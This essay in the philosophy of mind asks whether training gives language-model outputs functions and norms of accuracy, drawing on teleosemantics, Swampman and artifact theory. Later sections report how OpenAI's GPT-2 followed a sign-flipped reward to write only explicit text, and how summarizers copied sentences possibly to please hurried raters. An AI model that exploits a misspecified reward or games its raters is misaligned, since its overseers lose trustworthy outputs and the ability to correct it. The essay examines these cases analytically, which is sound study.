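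In practice, a training program uses calculus to find the slopes for all of a network's weights at once, without trying out alternatives. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, write that the methods for adjusting a network all come down to making small changes in the weights and checking whether they would have raised or lowered the error score. This description can make training sound like selection by trial and error. But the program responds to what a small change would do, whereas a selected effect is something that earlier items really did. On Neander's account, designers can also select things for effects that nothing has had yet, but only because they have beliefs or hopes, which a training program lacks.

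This difference is easy to exaggerate, because the size of each correction depends on the output that the current weights produced. If their outputs match the frequencies, the corrections cancel out and the weights stay roughly where they are; otherwise the weights move. So the weights persist partly because of what they did, even though they had no competitors.

Goldstein and Levinstein consider a different objection, that mutations are random while gradient descent changes weights in the direction of lower loss. They think this makes no difference to teleosemantics, because in both cases an optimization process creates a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. They are probably right that directed changes can be part of a selection process, but optimization alone isn't enough for a goal. A soap film on a wire frame shrinks to the smallest area it can easily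 reach, yet it has no goal that it pursues abnormally when a draught holds it out of shape. Their argument therefore needs to identify something else that networks have and soap films lack.

Rudy Arthur, a computer scientist at the University of Exeter, argues in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) that selection doesn't need rivals. Arthur's example is a lock with 23 wheels, each with 26 letters. Someone who spins all the wheels at random once a second would need about 10²⁵ years to hit on a particular phrase. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, about ten minutes is enough. There is only one lock, and nobody copies it, but it reaches a very unlikely state because it keeps each correct letter.

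According to Arthur, cumulative selection requires that a system's features vary at random, that some of its states last longer than others, and that each state last about as long as the states just before it. He thinks gradient descent meets these conditions. The program computes each correction from a random sample of the training text, which supplies the variation. Weights change more slowly the closer they are to the optimum, so the better ones last longer. The corrections are small, so the network doesn't lose its earlier progress.

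Arthur answers the objection that the corrections aren't purely random by pointing out that breeders also control variation, and breeding still counts as selection. But breeders choose among many puppies, so the comparison doesn't show that a process with no alternatives to choose among can be selection. And if the variation can be biased, the coffee seems to meet the conditions too. Its temperature fluctuates a little as the air moves, temperatures near the room's last longest, and each temperature is close to the one before. Arthur wants to explain how well-adapted states can arise without populations, and he doesn't claim that cumulative selection creates functions. He includes neural networks mostly to stimulate ideas. His account may explain how training finds good weights, but it doesn't show that the weights are supposed to be good.

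### Competition inside the network

Garson's extension of the selection theory no longer requires copying, but it still requires rivals. Garson defines a trait's function as the activity that contributed to its differential reproduction or retention within a biological population. Neurons don't reproduce, but some outlast others because of how they are connected. Garson thinks this can give them new functions during an animal's life.

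The word "population" excludes many things that merely last. On a beach, hard rocks outlast soft ones, but withstanding the sea isn't the function of their hardness. According to Garson, the rocks aren't a population because they don't affect one another's chances of lasting.

The same requirement separates two ways in which a brain can change with use. In what Garson calls neural construction, a connection between neurons grows stronger because it is often active. In neural selection, the brain forms more connections than it needs and then eliminates some in competition with others. On this theory, a connection gains a function only by lasting at the expense of another, which happens only in neural selection. Without this requirement, almost every connection strengthened by use would have a function, and the theory would have the same problem with self-perpetuating processes as Wright's.

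By this standard, the fall from 0.9 to 0.7 looks like construction, because the corrections reshape one output without keeping it in preference to another. Garson does count trial-and-error learning as selection. In an example from Garson's later work, an infant learns that a piercing cry brings its father more reliably than a softer one. But the infant has tried both cries, while a network that learns to predict text doesn't try 0.8 and 0.9 to see which works better.

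Later training can be much more like the infant's learning. Engineers often have a chatbot write several answers to the same question, score them, and make the better answers more probable and the others less probable. This is selection among alternatives that the chatbot actually produced. But if the score only counts right answers, it has the same effect as the linear score in the table and pushes the probability of the more likely answer towards 1. So the kind of training that most clearly meets Garson's condition may not favour accurate probabilities.

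Ordinary training on text also involves a kind of competition. The probabilities have to add up to 1, and each time a token occurs, training pushes its raw score up by as much as it pushes all the others down combined. So tokens affect one another's chances. But the competitors are tokens, such as "mat" and "banana", rather than possible probabilities for "mat", such as 0.7 and 0.9. Garson mentions a wading bird, the ruff, in which only about 1% of males mimic females. Selection can keep a form rare, and the features of those males still have functions, but it doesn't follow that the proportion has the function of being 1%. Similarly, competition between tokens might explain why "mat" has a share of 0.7 without implying that this share ought to match anything.

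Competition between the network's internal patterns is more promising. Suppose two patterns could each raise the probability of "mg" after a number in a medical text, where "mg" always follows. At first the network gives "mg" a probability of 0.5, so training strengthens each pattern in proportion to the remaining gap of 0.5. If one develops faster and raises the probability to 0.95, the gap shrinks to 0.05, and the push on the other pattern falls to a tenth of what it was. Engineers often add a penalty for large weights to the loss, and that penalty may shrink the slower pattern away. The faster pattern has then lasted and displaced the other because it helped to predict the next token.

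That seems close enough to neural selection for the pattern to have a function on Garson's theory, although his 2012 definition mentions only biological populations. In later statements, he drops the word "biological" and suggests that even some social institutions might qualify. But critics have shown that the population requirement is still too broad. In an example from the philosopher Peter Schulte, rocks rolling down a mountain smash into one another, so each affects how long the others last. Garson accepts that an adequate answer requires substantially revising his theory. Whatever excludes the rocks might also exclude the patterns in a network.

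### Feedback without rivals

On the philosopher Nicholas Shea's theory, a system can have functions without having competed against rivals. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain that for Shea, the functions that fix what a state represents can come from learning, design or stabilization as well as from evolution. The system's internal states must also play reliable roles in guiding successful behaviour. An accidental duplicate of a living person would represent nothing definite at first, but its states could acquire content once it began to learn from feedback. Landau and Keren criticize strong claims about what networks represent, but they think Shea's theory shows that the lack of an evolutionary history needn't be a decisive obstacle to representation.

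On this theory, training can give a network functions. Training repeatedly corrects the network according to how well its outputs fit the text, and this stabilizes the internal patterns that lead to outputs that fit.

The theories also differ about the network whose weights came from a random number generator. If engineers trained it further on the same kind of text, its output of 0.7 would receive an upward push of 0.3 seven times in ten and a downward push of 0.7 three times in ten. The pushes would cancel, so the output would stay at 0.7 on average. On Shea's theory, the network might still acquire functions, because feedback would now be keeping its patterns in place. On Garson's theory, the patterns would acquire no functions unless some of them outlasted others.

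Shea's requirement that states guide behaviour excludes the coffee, whose temperature doesn't guide anything. It also complicates the case of the 0.7. While a network learns to predict text, it only produces probabilities, so the 0.7 is its behaviour and not a state that guides it. The theory therefore applies most naturally to the patterns inside the network. Their function is to contribute to successful outputs, where success means low loss. Whether the 0.7 guides anything depends on who or what uses it later.

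A story in Cappelen and Dever's book shows how feedback might determine what a system is for. A programmer trains a network on a bank's past loans to predict which borrowers will default. Later she changes the feedback to how much money each decision cost the bank. The network then makes more errors about who will default, but the bank's profits rise. Cappelen and Dever suggest that the network has changed from a detector of defaults to a detector of costly defaults. If so, the extra errors don't count as mistakes, because predicting every default is no longer the network's function.

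For example, the new network might reject a loan of $100,000 with a 10% risk of default. If the bank would lose everything on a default and earn $5,000 otherwise, the expected loss is $10,000 and the expected gain is $4,500, so rejecting the loan makes sense. But if "reject" meant that the borrower would default, the network would be wrong in nine out of ten such cases.

By the same reasoning, if engineers switched from log loss to the linear score, they would change what the network's outputs were for, and an output of 1 for a token with a frequency of 0.7 would no longer be an error.

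An intentionalist can explain most of the loan story, since the programmer changed the feedback on purpose. The last stage is harder to explain that way. The programmer lets the network experiment with loans and gives it only the bank's overall financial state as feedback, because she doesn't trust her own understanding of finance. She still intends the bank to do well, but she no longer knows what the network is selecting for. If it is selecting for something definite, training must have determined what that is.

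One could go further and say that a network's proper functions come only from what shaped it. A base model that learned only to predict text would then have the function of continuing text, and it wouldn't acquire the function of answering trivia questions when people started using it for a quiz. On Williams's account of deployment functions, it would acquire that function immediately. Cappelen and Dever list designers' intentions, whatever promotes the system's own equivalent of survival, and the goals of people and machine taken together as possible sources of an AI system's purpose, but they don't choose among them.

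### What the training program is for

Any theory that gives functions to things that have lasted through training faces a further problem with the 0.7. The weights have lasted, but the number that a phone computes today didn't exist during training. The prompt may also be new, so training may never have corrected the network's output for it. If the 0.7 has a function, it probably has one because something with a function produced it, as with a chameleon's new shade of brown.

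Brandon Conley, one of Garson's critics, thinks the same is true of connections in the brain. As Garson reports, Conley denies that a connection can get a direct function by outlasting others, since connections don't reproduce. But the brain's mechanisms for producing and pruning connections evolved, and a connection can derive its function from them.

Conley's approach fits language models well. For years, engineers have copied the training program, which computes log loss and adjusts weights, from one project to the next, while other methods have fallen out of use. If they kept it because it produced networks that predicted well, then producing such networks is its direct function, even on Millikan's strict theory. The weights and the 0.7 then derive their functions from the program. This doesn't require rivals within the network or an engineer who cares about accurate probabilities.

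This also explains why training differs from the cooling of a cup of coffee. The training program exists partly because it made earlier networks fit their training texts, while no mechanism exists because it brought earlier cups of coffee to room temperature.

But Garson's objection to derived functions applies here. One area of the brain responds to written words, but it can't have evolved for reading, because writing is too recent. It might derive its function from a mechanism for recognizing shapes, for communicating, or for tracking patterns in the environment, and it isn't obvious how to choose between them. Similarly, engineers may have kept the training program because its networks had accurate probabilities, scored well on tests, or wrote text that people liked.

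A chameleon's colour mechanism hides it by matching its surroundings, so matching is part of the mechanism's job. Similarly, if training with log loss improved the program's text by making its probabilities fit the training text more closely, then producing probabilities that fit is part of the program's job, even if engineers only wanted good text. But that historical claim might be false. If closer fit had made no difference to the quality of the text, engineers might have kept the program only because it was fast, and a probability it outputs, such as 0.7, would get no accuracy function from that history.

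### Choosing among finished networks

Engineers usually compare several versions of a network during training. They start several runs and stop the worst ones. They save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals and release the one that does best on text held back from training. Other engineers then copy the recipe, which includes the network's layout, the mixture of text and the schedule of step sizes.

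These choices are selection in the ordinary sense, because the rejected networks actually existed and did worse. If the runs compete for a limited number of computers, they also affect one another's chances of lasting, as Garson requires. Recipes also form lineages of copies that have competitors, so they can have direct functions on Millikan's theory.

People choose among networks by their overall results. Suppose network A gives a probability of 0.9 to a token with a frequency of 0.7, and network B gives it 0.7. If such cases are rare, A's error barely raises its average loss, so engineers who want the lowest average loss will keep A if it does slightly better elsewhere. They keep the 0.9 despite its inaccuracy, because it comes with the rest of A. This kind of selection might give the whole network the function of predicting text well, but by itself it explains much less about any particular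 output.

Gradient descent corrects individual outputs, so it can supply some of the detail that selection among networks leaves out. But the two processes can favour different things. Log loss pushes an output towards 0.7, while a company that keeps whichever chatbot gives the most right answers may keep one that says 0.9. Garson accepts that different selection processes can give a thing conflicting functions, and he considers this an interesting result. For instance, evolution may have given the brain's reward system the function of seeking food and sex, while learning gives it the function of seeking cocaine. If Garson is right, both the standard set by log loss and the one set by the company's selection could apply to the 0.9.

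Training and people can select the same thing for different reasons, as happened with an older method called Word2Vec. It produces a list of numbers for each word by training a small network to predict which words appear near one another. Engineers then usually discard the network's predictions and keep the lists, which other programs use to handle words with similar meanings. Training shaped the lists because they helped with prediction, but people copied them because they helped with other things. The predictions helped produce the lists, but nobody selected them for anything once training was over. A talk abstract from Umeå University proposes Word2Vec as a starting point for applying teleosemantics to language models, and says the talk will discuss how intentions affect the functions of artifacts.

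Garson says that a trait's function depends on its history and not on anyone's current goals, even when minds take part in selection. On his view, the functions a network gets from training are not simply its makers' intentions, although people usually have purposes in mind when they choose among networks.

### By-products

Even if training can create functions, not everything a trained network does need be a function. A pattern that helps predict "mg" after a dose might also respond faintly to telephone numbers, because the weights that detect one kind of number also detect the other. If that response never affected the loss, training didn't keep it for what it does, and it is a by-product, like the sound a heart makes when it pumps blood.

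Researchers often try to find out what a part of a network does by switching it off (ablation) or editing its activity. Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Goldstein and Levinstein report that a separate program could read the state of each square from the model's internal activity with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers edited that activity as though a square had changed, the model's predicted moves changed accordingly.

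This is good evidence that the model uses the activity to choose its moves, but it doesn't show why the activity is there. The programming mistake that cut off a chatbot's answers would pass the same kind of test, because removing it would increase errors, even though nobody had kept it to prevent them. Ablation can also miss a real function. A person can live well after losing one kidney because the other filters enough blood, but filtering blood was still the lost kidney's function. A network might likewise have two patterns that do the same job, so switching off either one alone would make no difference.

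Checkpoints provide some of the missing history. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a study in which Nanda and colleagues followed a small network as it learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, in which nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock. Early in training, the network got 100% of its training sums right but did badly on sums it hadn't seen, because it had memorized the answers. After 10,000 passes through the training data, it did well on new sums too. By then it had developed a general method that treats numbers as positions on a circle and adds them by going round it. The parts that had stored memorized answers then disappeared.

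This looks more like selection than anything in the gradient calculation, since one network contained two ways of getting the answers and kept only one, the circle method. That method could solve new sums, but those sums played no part in training, so success on them can't explain why the method lasted. The number of right answers on the training sums can't explain it either, since memorizing had already got them all right. The explanation must involve something else that affected training. Perhaps the circle method gave the right answers with more confidence, or with smaller weights, which would matter if the loss included a penalty for large ones. Checkpoints show when a part appeared and what it did at each stage, but not which of its effects explains why it stayed.

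A further experiment could test that. Suppose researchers think that training kept a pattern because it helps a network repeat names from earlier in a text. They could train a second network from the same starting weights on the same text, but replace the names so that none of them occurred twice. If the pattern developed anyway, helping with repeated names probably wasn't the reason it developed in the first network. If it didn't develop, the case for a selected effect would be much stronger, although the changed text might have stopped the pattern from developing for some other reason. Biologists can't rerun the evolution of the heart like this. The experiment takes little computing for a small network, but few people outside the companies that build the largest models have the starting weights, training text and computers to try it on those models.

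## Cases where the makers' purpose and the training history differ

Suppose an experiment like this showed that training kept certain patterns in a network because they made its outputs match the frequencies. A critic could still say that the standard is the engineers' and not the network's, since the engineers arranged the training. The critic's argument has two premises:

1. Engineers chose log loss to get good probabilities, so the norm of accuracy exists because they set it.
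2. A norm that exists because someone set it belongs to whoever set it.

It follows that the norm of accuracy belongs to the engineers.

The first premise is true of some engineers, but others use log loss out of habit or because it trains well. The second has a counterexample, even though it sounds like common sense. When a parent sets a child's bedtime at eight o'clock, only the child can break that norm by staying up later.

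The critic might answer that a norm belongs to whoever can cancel it. If a parent lets a child stay up, the child breaks no rule by being awake at nine. Similarly, accuracy would be the engineers' norm if the outputs no longer had to be accurate once the engineers stopped wanting accuracy. This is a better premise, but it isn't obviously true of everything people shape for a purpose, and animal breeding is a good test of it.

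### A sheepdog without sheep

For many generations, shepherds kept the puppies of dogs that were good at gathering sheep. Young sheepdogs now tend to circle and stalk other animals before anyone teaches them to. Suppose a retiring shepherd gives his last puppy to a city family who only want a pet. An inherited quirk makes the puppy run straight at groups of animals, so they scatter. Is anything wrong with its herding?

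If herding has a function only because of what people want, that function ended when the shepherd gave the puppy away, and nothing is wrong. If the function comes from the history of breeding, the puppy's herding is still for gathering sheep, and the herding is defective. Both answers are reasonable. The critic assumes that the function ended, which is the point in dispute.

The anthropologist Dan Sperber thinks domesticated plants and animals have both biological and cultural functions, and perform each by performing the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his example of seedless grapes, which still perform the biological function of fruit, spreading the plant, because people like eating them and so grow more vines from cuttings. Herding may work the same way, since a dog that gathers sheep well gets food and mates. If so, the shepherds' choices gave herding a function that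 serves the dog as well as the shepherds.

Breeding shows that the critic can't take the second premise for granted, but it doesn't show that a trained network has a function of its own. Goldstein and Levinstein call training a form of artificial selection, and engineers do copy a network that predicts well, much as growers take cuttings from a vine. But breeders changed traits that already had functions. Fruit attracted animals before anyone grew vines, and herding in dogs is a modified form of the hunting that wolves do. An untrained network is a set of random numbers, and nothing in it had a function before people got involved.

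### Five cases

The theories are easier to compare where the makers' purpose differs from what training favoured, or where one of the two is missing. The table shows what the outputs are for, according to each theory, in five such cases.

The intentionalist column counts only the makers' intentions, following Eaton's definition of the view. The etiological column is based on the assumption, made for the sake of argument, that training can give a network functions, as it can on Shea's theory. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) explains that, on Shea's theory, an outcome is successful if outcomes of that kind helped, in the system's history, to create or reinforce the disposition that produced it. The deployment column follows Williams's view that a system's functions come from whatever people design, deploy or use it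 to do.

| Case | Intentionalist | Etiological | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Two teams do identical training runs, one for a phone keyboard and one for a lesson on overconfidence | Matching frequencies for the keyboard team, showing overconfidence for the teachers | Matching frequencies in both networks | Matching frequencies for the keyboard team, showing overconfidence for the teachers |
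| 2. An engineer uses log loss only because it is the default | Whatever she wants the model for | Matching frequencies | Whatever people want or use the model for |
| 3. A sign error reverses the training signal | What the engineers wanted | What the reversed signal rewarded (Shea), or what the engineers wanted (Millikan) | What the engineers wanted |
| 4. An archive uses a finished model to find scanning errors | What the makers wanted | Predicting text like the training text | Finding scanning errors, besides what the makers designed it for |
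| 5. The same weights arise by chance | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing until someone uses the network |

### The same run for different reasons

In the first case, the keyboard team and the teachers each train a small network for a long time on very little text, which tends to make networks overconfident. They use the same code, text and random starting point, so they end up with the same weights. Both networks give a probability of 0.9 to a token with a frequency of 0.7. This disappoints the keyboard team but delights the teachers, who wanted to show students what overconfidence looks like.

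Eaton imagines that an explosion has killed all life on Earth and that a Martian archaeologist finds two indistinguishable objects in places far apart. She cannot learn what they are for by examining them under a microscope. If the objects were these two networks, and she also recovered complete records of their training, the records would be identical too. An intentionalist would say she should look for evidence of what the teams intended, such as their emails.

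An etiological theorist may object to that, because the emails made no difference to any correction in either run. But we judge many products by what their makers intended. If one baker forgets the yeast and another leaves it out to make flatbread, their loaves may be identical, but only the first baker's loaf is a failure.

On the etiological account, the teachers' network fails by doing exactly what everyone involved wanted. Millikan can soften this verdict by adding that the network's outputs have a derived function, which comes from the teachers' intention and which they perform very well. That seems right, but then the teachers' intention, not the training history, explains why the network suits them.

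The critic's first premise is false in the second case, because the engineer didn't choose log loss to get good probabilities. If she wants only fluent text, an intentionalist will say that the outputs are for producing fluent text. But if she later reads that log loss rewards accurate probabilities, and is pleased, the intentionalist has to say whether the finished network now has a new standard to meet.

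The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar question about a path between a kitchen and a vegetable garden. People may wear the path without meaning to, or make an identical one on purpose by walking back and forth. It isn't clear whether the accidental path would become an artifact if its owner noticed it and approved, or only if she started sweeping the leaves off it. For the engineer, approval doesn't seem to be enough. She would have to start relying on the probabilities, and then her reliance, rather than her choice of log loss, would be the source of the norm.

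The critic could trace the norm back to the people who made log loss the default. But those people may have cared more about easy computation than about accuracy, and it would be strange if a probability of 0.9 that a model gives today were an error because of what somebody intended decades ago. Etiological theorists avoid this problem, because the corrections made in training are the same whatever anyone was thinking. They may have to accept a standard that nobody has ever cared about, but they can reply that hearts had the function of pumping blood for hundreds of millions of years before anybody knew it.

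### A reversed reward

The sign error is a real case that Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI describe in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They wanted GPT-2, which had already learned to predict text, to continue stories in a "positive and happy" way. People picked the best of four continuations at a time. A second network, the reward model, learned from these choices to score new continuations, and further training made high-scoring continuations more likely. To keep the text natural, the researchers subtracted a penalty from the score that grew as the model moved away from the original GPT-2. This penalty was the Kullback–Leibler divergence multiplied by a weight, β.

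In the ideal case, such training multiplies the original probability of each continuation by e^(r/β), where r is the continuation's score, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. The researchers say this would usually produce incoherent text, presumably because the total reward included the penalty, so reversing it would have encouraged the model to stray from natural language. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model kept writing natural text while it learned to get the lowest possible scores, as though the factor had become e^(−r/β).

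Suppose, as a made-up example, that GPT-2 writes a sexually explicit continuation 1% of the time, and that these continuations score −6 while all others score 0. If β is 1, the intended training makes explicit continuations about 400 times rarer, or roughly one in 40,000. With the sign reversed, they make up about 80% of the output.

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a training run in which a bug reversed the sign of the reward. The researchers had told raters to score explicit content very low, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else, however innocent the beginning of the story. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after training had finished. They suggest that any rater should have been able to stop the run, as a worker can stop the line at a Toyota factory.

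For intentionalists, the model was supposed to write happy text, because the researchers wanted it to, and it failed. Shea's theory counts explicit text as success, because the training reinforced it, and this verdict is harder to accept. Defenders can fairly reply that "success" here means only a fit with what the history reinforced, and that the history explains why the model wrote such text after any prompt. But this seems to leave the norm with very little content. The researchers called the error a bug, and it would be odd to tell them that their model was doing what it was supposed to do.

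Millikan has a better answer. If the training program has the function of producing models that write what people prefer, then it malfunctioned on this run, but the model still derives the function of writing happy text from the program. So an etiological theorist can agree with the engineers, but only by considering more than the corrections this network received.

OpenAI's error concerned later training with a reward, not log loss. If someone reversed the sign of log loss, the average push on a token's raw score would be the network's probability minus the true frequency. For a token with a frequency of 0.7, the push would be 0.2 upward at an output of 0.9 and 0.2 downward at an output of 0.5. The output would keep moving toward 1 or 0, depending on which side of 0.7 it started. On Shea's theory, an output of 1 would then be a success because it was so inaccurate. So if training with ordinary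 log loss gives outputs an accuracy function, it does so because of the direction of the corrections, and a history of training alone isn't enough.

Mistakes can also turn out to be useful. Eaton mentions Teflon, which came from a botched attempt to make a new refrigerant. Suppose a colleague had kept OpenAI's explicit model to test a filter for offensive text. On Williams's account, testing the filter would immediately become one of the model's functions. On Eaton's, it would become a function if people then reproduced the model for that purpose. An intentionalist who counts only the makers' intentions would have to say that the model's function was still to write happy text, which seems implausible.

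### A new job for an old model

In the fourth case, an archive scans old letters with handwriting software that sometimes misreads words. To find these errors, the archivists download a model trained on modern text and flag every word to which it gives a probability below 0.0001. One writer spelled "show" as "shew", a common spelling at the time. The model gives "shew" a probability of 0.00001, which matches how often modern writers use it in such sentences. The archive's program therefore flags the word as a misreading, although the handwriting software read it correctly.

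Judged by its training, the model has made no error. On Williams's account it has, because people now use it to find misread words and it led them to a correct one by giving that word a low probability. Opponents will object that this account makes a good model faulty just because somebody else adopted it, even though nothing inside it changed. Williams can reply that the archivists want fewer false alarms and need to know which outputs cause them, which they can't learn from a verdict that the model is working properly.

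The etiological theorist faces the opposite complaint, that if the archive relied on the model for twenty years, it seems odd to deny that finding errors was ever its function. She can answer that functions change when people start keeping or copying things for a new effect, as happened with the ears of Basset Hounds. This answer works if the archivists compare several models and keep the best. If they have only one model and never think of replacing it, they haven't selected it, at least in Millikan's sense, which requires competitors.

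It's also hard to say when using a thing becomes making a new one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a shell that someone brings home from the beach to use as a paperweight. Carrying it home may not count as modifying it, but washing or polishing it might. Similarly, the archivists might change only their threshold of 0.0001, or they might train the model further on old letters. An intentionalist who counts only makers' intentions has to decide when the archivists become makers, and any exact point will seem arbitrary.

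### Swampman and the random network

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that a freak event in a swamp produced an exact physical copy of him, which philosophers call Swampman. Swampman would talk like Davidson and seem to remember Davidson's life, but he would have no evolutionary history. In this he is like the accidental double whose heart has no function on Millikan's theory. Cappelen and Dever mention Swampman as a standard difficulty for teleosemantics.

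In the network version, a random number generator produces the weights of a particular trained network by chance. If the network has a billion weights, each stored in 16 bits, there are 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings. If every setting is equally likely, the probability of producing those weights is about one in 10 to the power of 4.8 billion.

*What really lives in the swamp?*, a paper forthcoming in *Philosophy of Science*, begins with a joke that an iPhone created by a random quantum fluctuation would still cost $579. It would presumably lack a warranty, though, because nobody had made or sold it. The dispute over Swampman is largely about whether a function is like the price, which depends on what people would pay now, or like the warranty, which depends on where the phone came from.

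Millikan's reply to Swampman relies on real kinds, her term for groups whose members are alike for a good reason, so that what we learn about some of them reliably holds for the rest. People have similar minds because they have similar evolutionary histories. Swampman resembles them only because a philosopher described him that way, so he doesn't belong to the same kind and can't be a counterexample to a theory about it.

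The paper accepts this reply but argues that Swampman can still be useful, just as cardboard prey is useful to biologists. Toads respond to moving cut-outs of worms much as they do to real worms, which shows that their hunting doesn't depend on most other features of a worm. The experiment is informative even though cardboard isn't food. Similarly, we can imagine taking away a creature's history and ask whether scientists could explain its behaviour as well as before.

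Suppose we send Swampman to one neuroscience laboratory and Davidson to another, without telling the scientists which is which. If explanations that appeal to representations depend on a history of selection, the scientists who get Swampman should be at some disadvantage. The paper finds no such disadvantage. Their models would predict behaviour just as well and be just as useful to doctors, and nothing else about Swampman seems to make up for the missing history. The paper concludes that if a scientific kind should be defined by its role in explanations, we shouldn't define representation by a history of selection.

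Some defenders of teleosemantics say that Swampman would soon have a history, because he would learn things during his first morning. The paper proposes examining him before he has had time to learn. It also objects that if a few minutes of learning is enough, these theories may not need evolution at all. A network avoids this complication because its weights stay fixed when people use it, so the random network could run for years without acquiring a history of training.

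The paper's argument seems right as applied to explaining how a network computes its outputs, and there it is almost trivial. The two laboratories would receive identical files, so both could make the same discoveries by switching off parts of their networks.

But the experiment leaves out some uses of history. The paper explicitly sets aside how Swampman came by his abilities. For networks, the equivalent question is why an output is 0.7 and not 0.4. One network gives that output because of its training, and the other gives it only by chance.

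Keeping the scientists ignorant also hides a difference in what they could reasonably predict. Before testing a network, someone who knows that engineers trained it with log loss can expect it to match frequencies in similar text, while someone who knows only that its weights came from a random number generator has no basis for that expectation. Scientists who didn't know where the random network came from might expect it to match, but they would be right by luck. Millikan's real kinds are meant to capture this difference. The paper replies to a related objection that science does much more than generalize, and that kinds defined without selection might support the same generalizations. That may be so, but a theory that ignores history needs another justification for the expectation.

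One alternative is to look at how well a thing's structure fits a purpose, whatever its origin. *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, a forum post, calls a thing that fits well "structurally optimized", as opposed to "historically optimized". On this view, Swampman's thoughts would have meaning from the start, but so would the symbols "1+1=2" if drifting gas happened to form them. A reader of the post answers that the gas, unlike Swampman, has no mechanism that produces or uses such symbols. This excludes the gas, but it makes content depend on how a state works within a system rather than on optimization.

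The post also half-seriously suggests that the person who invents Swampman does the optimizing by choosing a creature with sensible thoughts. The suggestion also applies to networks. Suppose an engineer generated random networks until one predicted text well, and kept that one. She would have selected it for its predictions, even though no training had corrected its weights. A network would have no history of selection only if nobody had searched for it.

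### What the disagreements are about

Experiments could settle some of these disagreements, because they are about what happened in training. OpenAI's researchers also trained models to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. They told the raters to penalize inaccuracy but said nothing about copying. The models copied whole sentences 98% of the time for news articles and 71% of the time for Reddit posts. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind and judged 29 of the news summaries and 26 of the Reddit summaries accurate.

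*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* offers two explanations for the model's copying. Copying may have lasted because it is an easy way to be accurate, or the raters may have looked mainly for copying because that let them work quickly. The raters also preferred the model's summaries to ones written by people, which the researchers thought were better. An etiological theorist needs to know which explanation is right before she can say whether the copying was for accuracy or for pleasing hurried raters. Researchers could find out by asking raters to choose between accurate paraphrases and copied sentences that misrepresent the article. The critic's first premise is a similar factual claim, about why engineers chose log loss.

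In the case of the two teams, by contrast, everyone can agree about what each team wanted and about every correction in the two runs. If we drop the word "function" and describe only what training favoured and what each team wanted, little disagreement remains. The same is true of much of the dispute over the archive.

These disputes may not be merely verbal, however, because "function" might name a single property that one side has described wrongly. According to *Artifacts and organisms*, most philosophers explain functions etiologically, but they don't explain natural and artificial functions in the same way. Many hope to cover both by combining a theory of selected effects with one based on intentions. If that combination is the best we can do, the critic is wrong to make us choose between the makers' intentions and the training history.

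The Swampman case raises a disagreement about what talk of functions is meant to explain. Williams is thinking of researchers who want to repair a model in use, and they can usually ignore where its weights came from. *What really lives in the swamp?* recommends studying such explanations first and basing definitions of function on them. Etiological theorists often want to explain why a thing is there at all, as Wright did, and for that they need its history.

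Whether the critic's conclusion holds depends on which of these explanations we want. If we use functions to judge whether a product satisfies the people who ordered it, the accuracy norm belongs to those people and stops applying when they want something else. But their wishes explain very little about why a network outputs 0.7 rather than 0.4. The engineer who used log loss by default was not aiming for accurate probabilities, yet her network's outputs still moved towards the frequencies.

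## What the outputs are supposed to be accurate about

Those frequencies are frequencies in text, and people write many things that aren't true. Many people believe, for example, that goldfish forget everything within seconds, although experimenters have trained them to remember things for months. Suppose a network's training text often contains the words "A goldfish can remember things for a few", and the next word is "seconds" 60% of the time and "months" the other 40%. Log loss is then lowest when the network gives "seconds" a probability of 0.6, for an average penalty of 0.673 nats. A network that gave "seconds" a probability of only 0.1, which would better fit the evidence about goldfish, would have an average penalty of 1.424 nats.

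Even if training makes accuracy a function of the outputs, we can't yet tell whether the 0.6 is a success. It is exactly right as an estimate of how often "seconds" comes next in such text, but badly wrong as an estimate of the chance that goldfish forget within seconds. Companies also pay people to rate a chatbot's answers, and perhaps the number is supposed to match the share of raters who would approve of "seconds". In that case, 0.6 is too low if three quarters of the raters believe the falsehood.

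Text, facts and raters' approval usually agree, so the difference between them is easy to overlook. Most texts that mention Paris's location place it in France, which is correct, and raters approve of that answer. To tell which of the three the outputs are supposed to match, we need a case in which many people are wrong.

Text is the easiest target to defend for a base model, which has only learned to predict text. If goldfish did forget within seconds, but people had written the same texts, every correction in training would have been the same. Even this target depends on people's choices, because engineers decide which texts to include. If they removed internet forums and kept encyclopedias, the share of "seconds" might fall from 60% to 10% without any change in goldfish or in what most people believe. Ruyant similarly argues in *What do Large Language Models Represent?* that language models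 represent a class of appropriate linguistic production, which their makers construct, rather than directly representing the world.

### From text to the world

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), by the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, defends the more ambitious view that a network trained on text can have internal states that are about the world, regardless of how people interpret them. Such a state must carry information about something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

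The condition about information is fairly easy to meet. Some people who write about goldfish have kept them, and others have read books by people who have, so their texts carry information about real fish. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that people also rely on such indirect connections, for instance when they learn about quarks from books. They concede that language models differ substantially from animals in relying on them completely.

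The condition about selection is harder to meet, because predicting the next token seems to concern only text. In a 2025 draft, Coelho Mollo and Millière call next-token prediction the network's proximate function and distinguish it from ultimate functions, the broader goals that a network achieves by predicting tokens. Similarly, a heart contracts to move blood, and moves blood to supply the body with oxygen. A network might predict tokens in order to describe the world correctly, if training selected it for giving correct descriptions.

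Their main argument is that fine-tuning can do this. They imagine judges who compare pairs of answers and always choose the more truthful one. Internal states persist through this training if they help the network produce truthful answers. They help by carrying information about the facts, so they acquire the function of tracking the facts. A chatbot that sometimes invents things can still have such states, since a state can have a function and fail to perform it.

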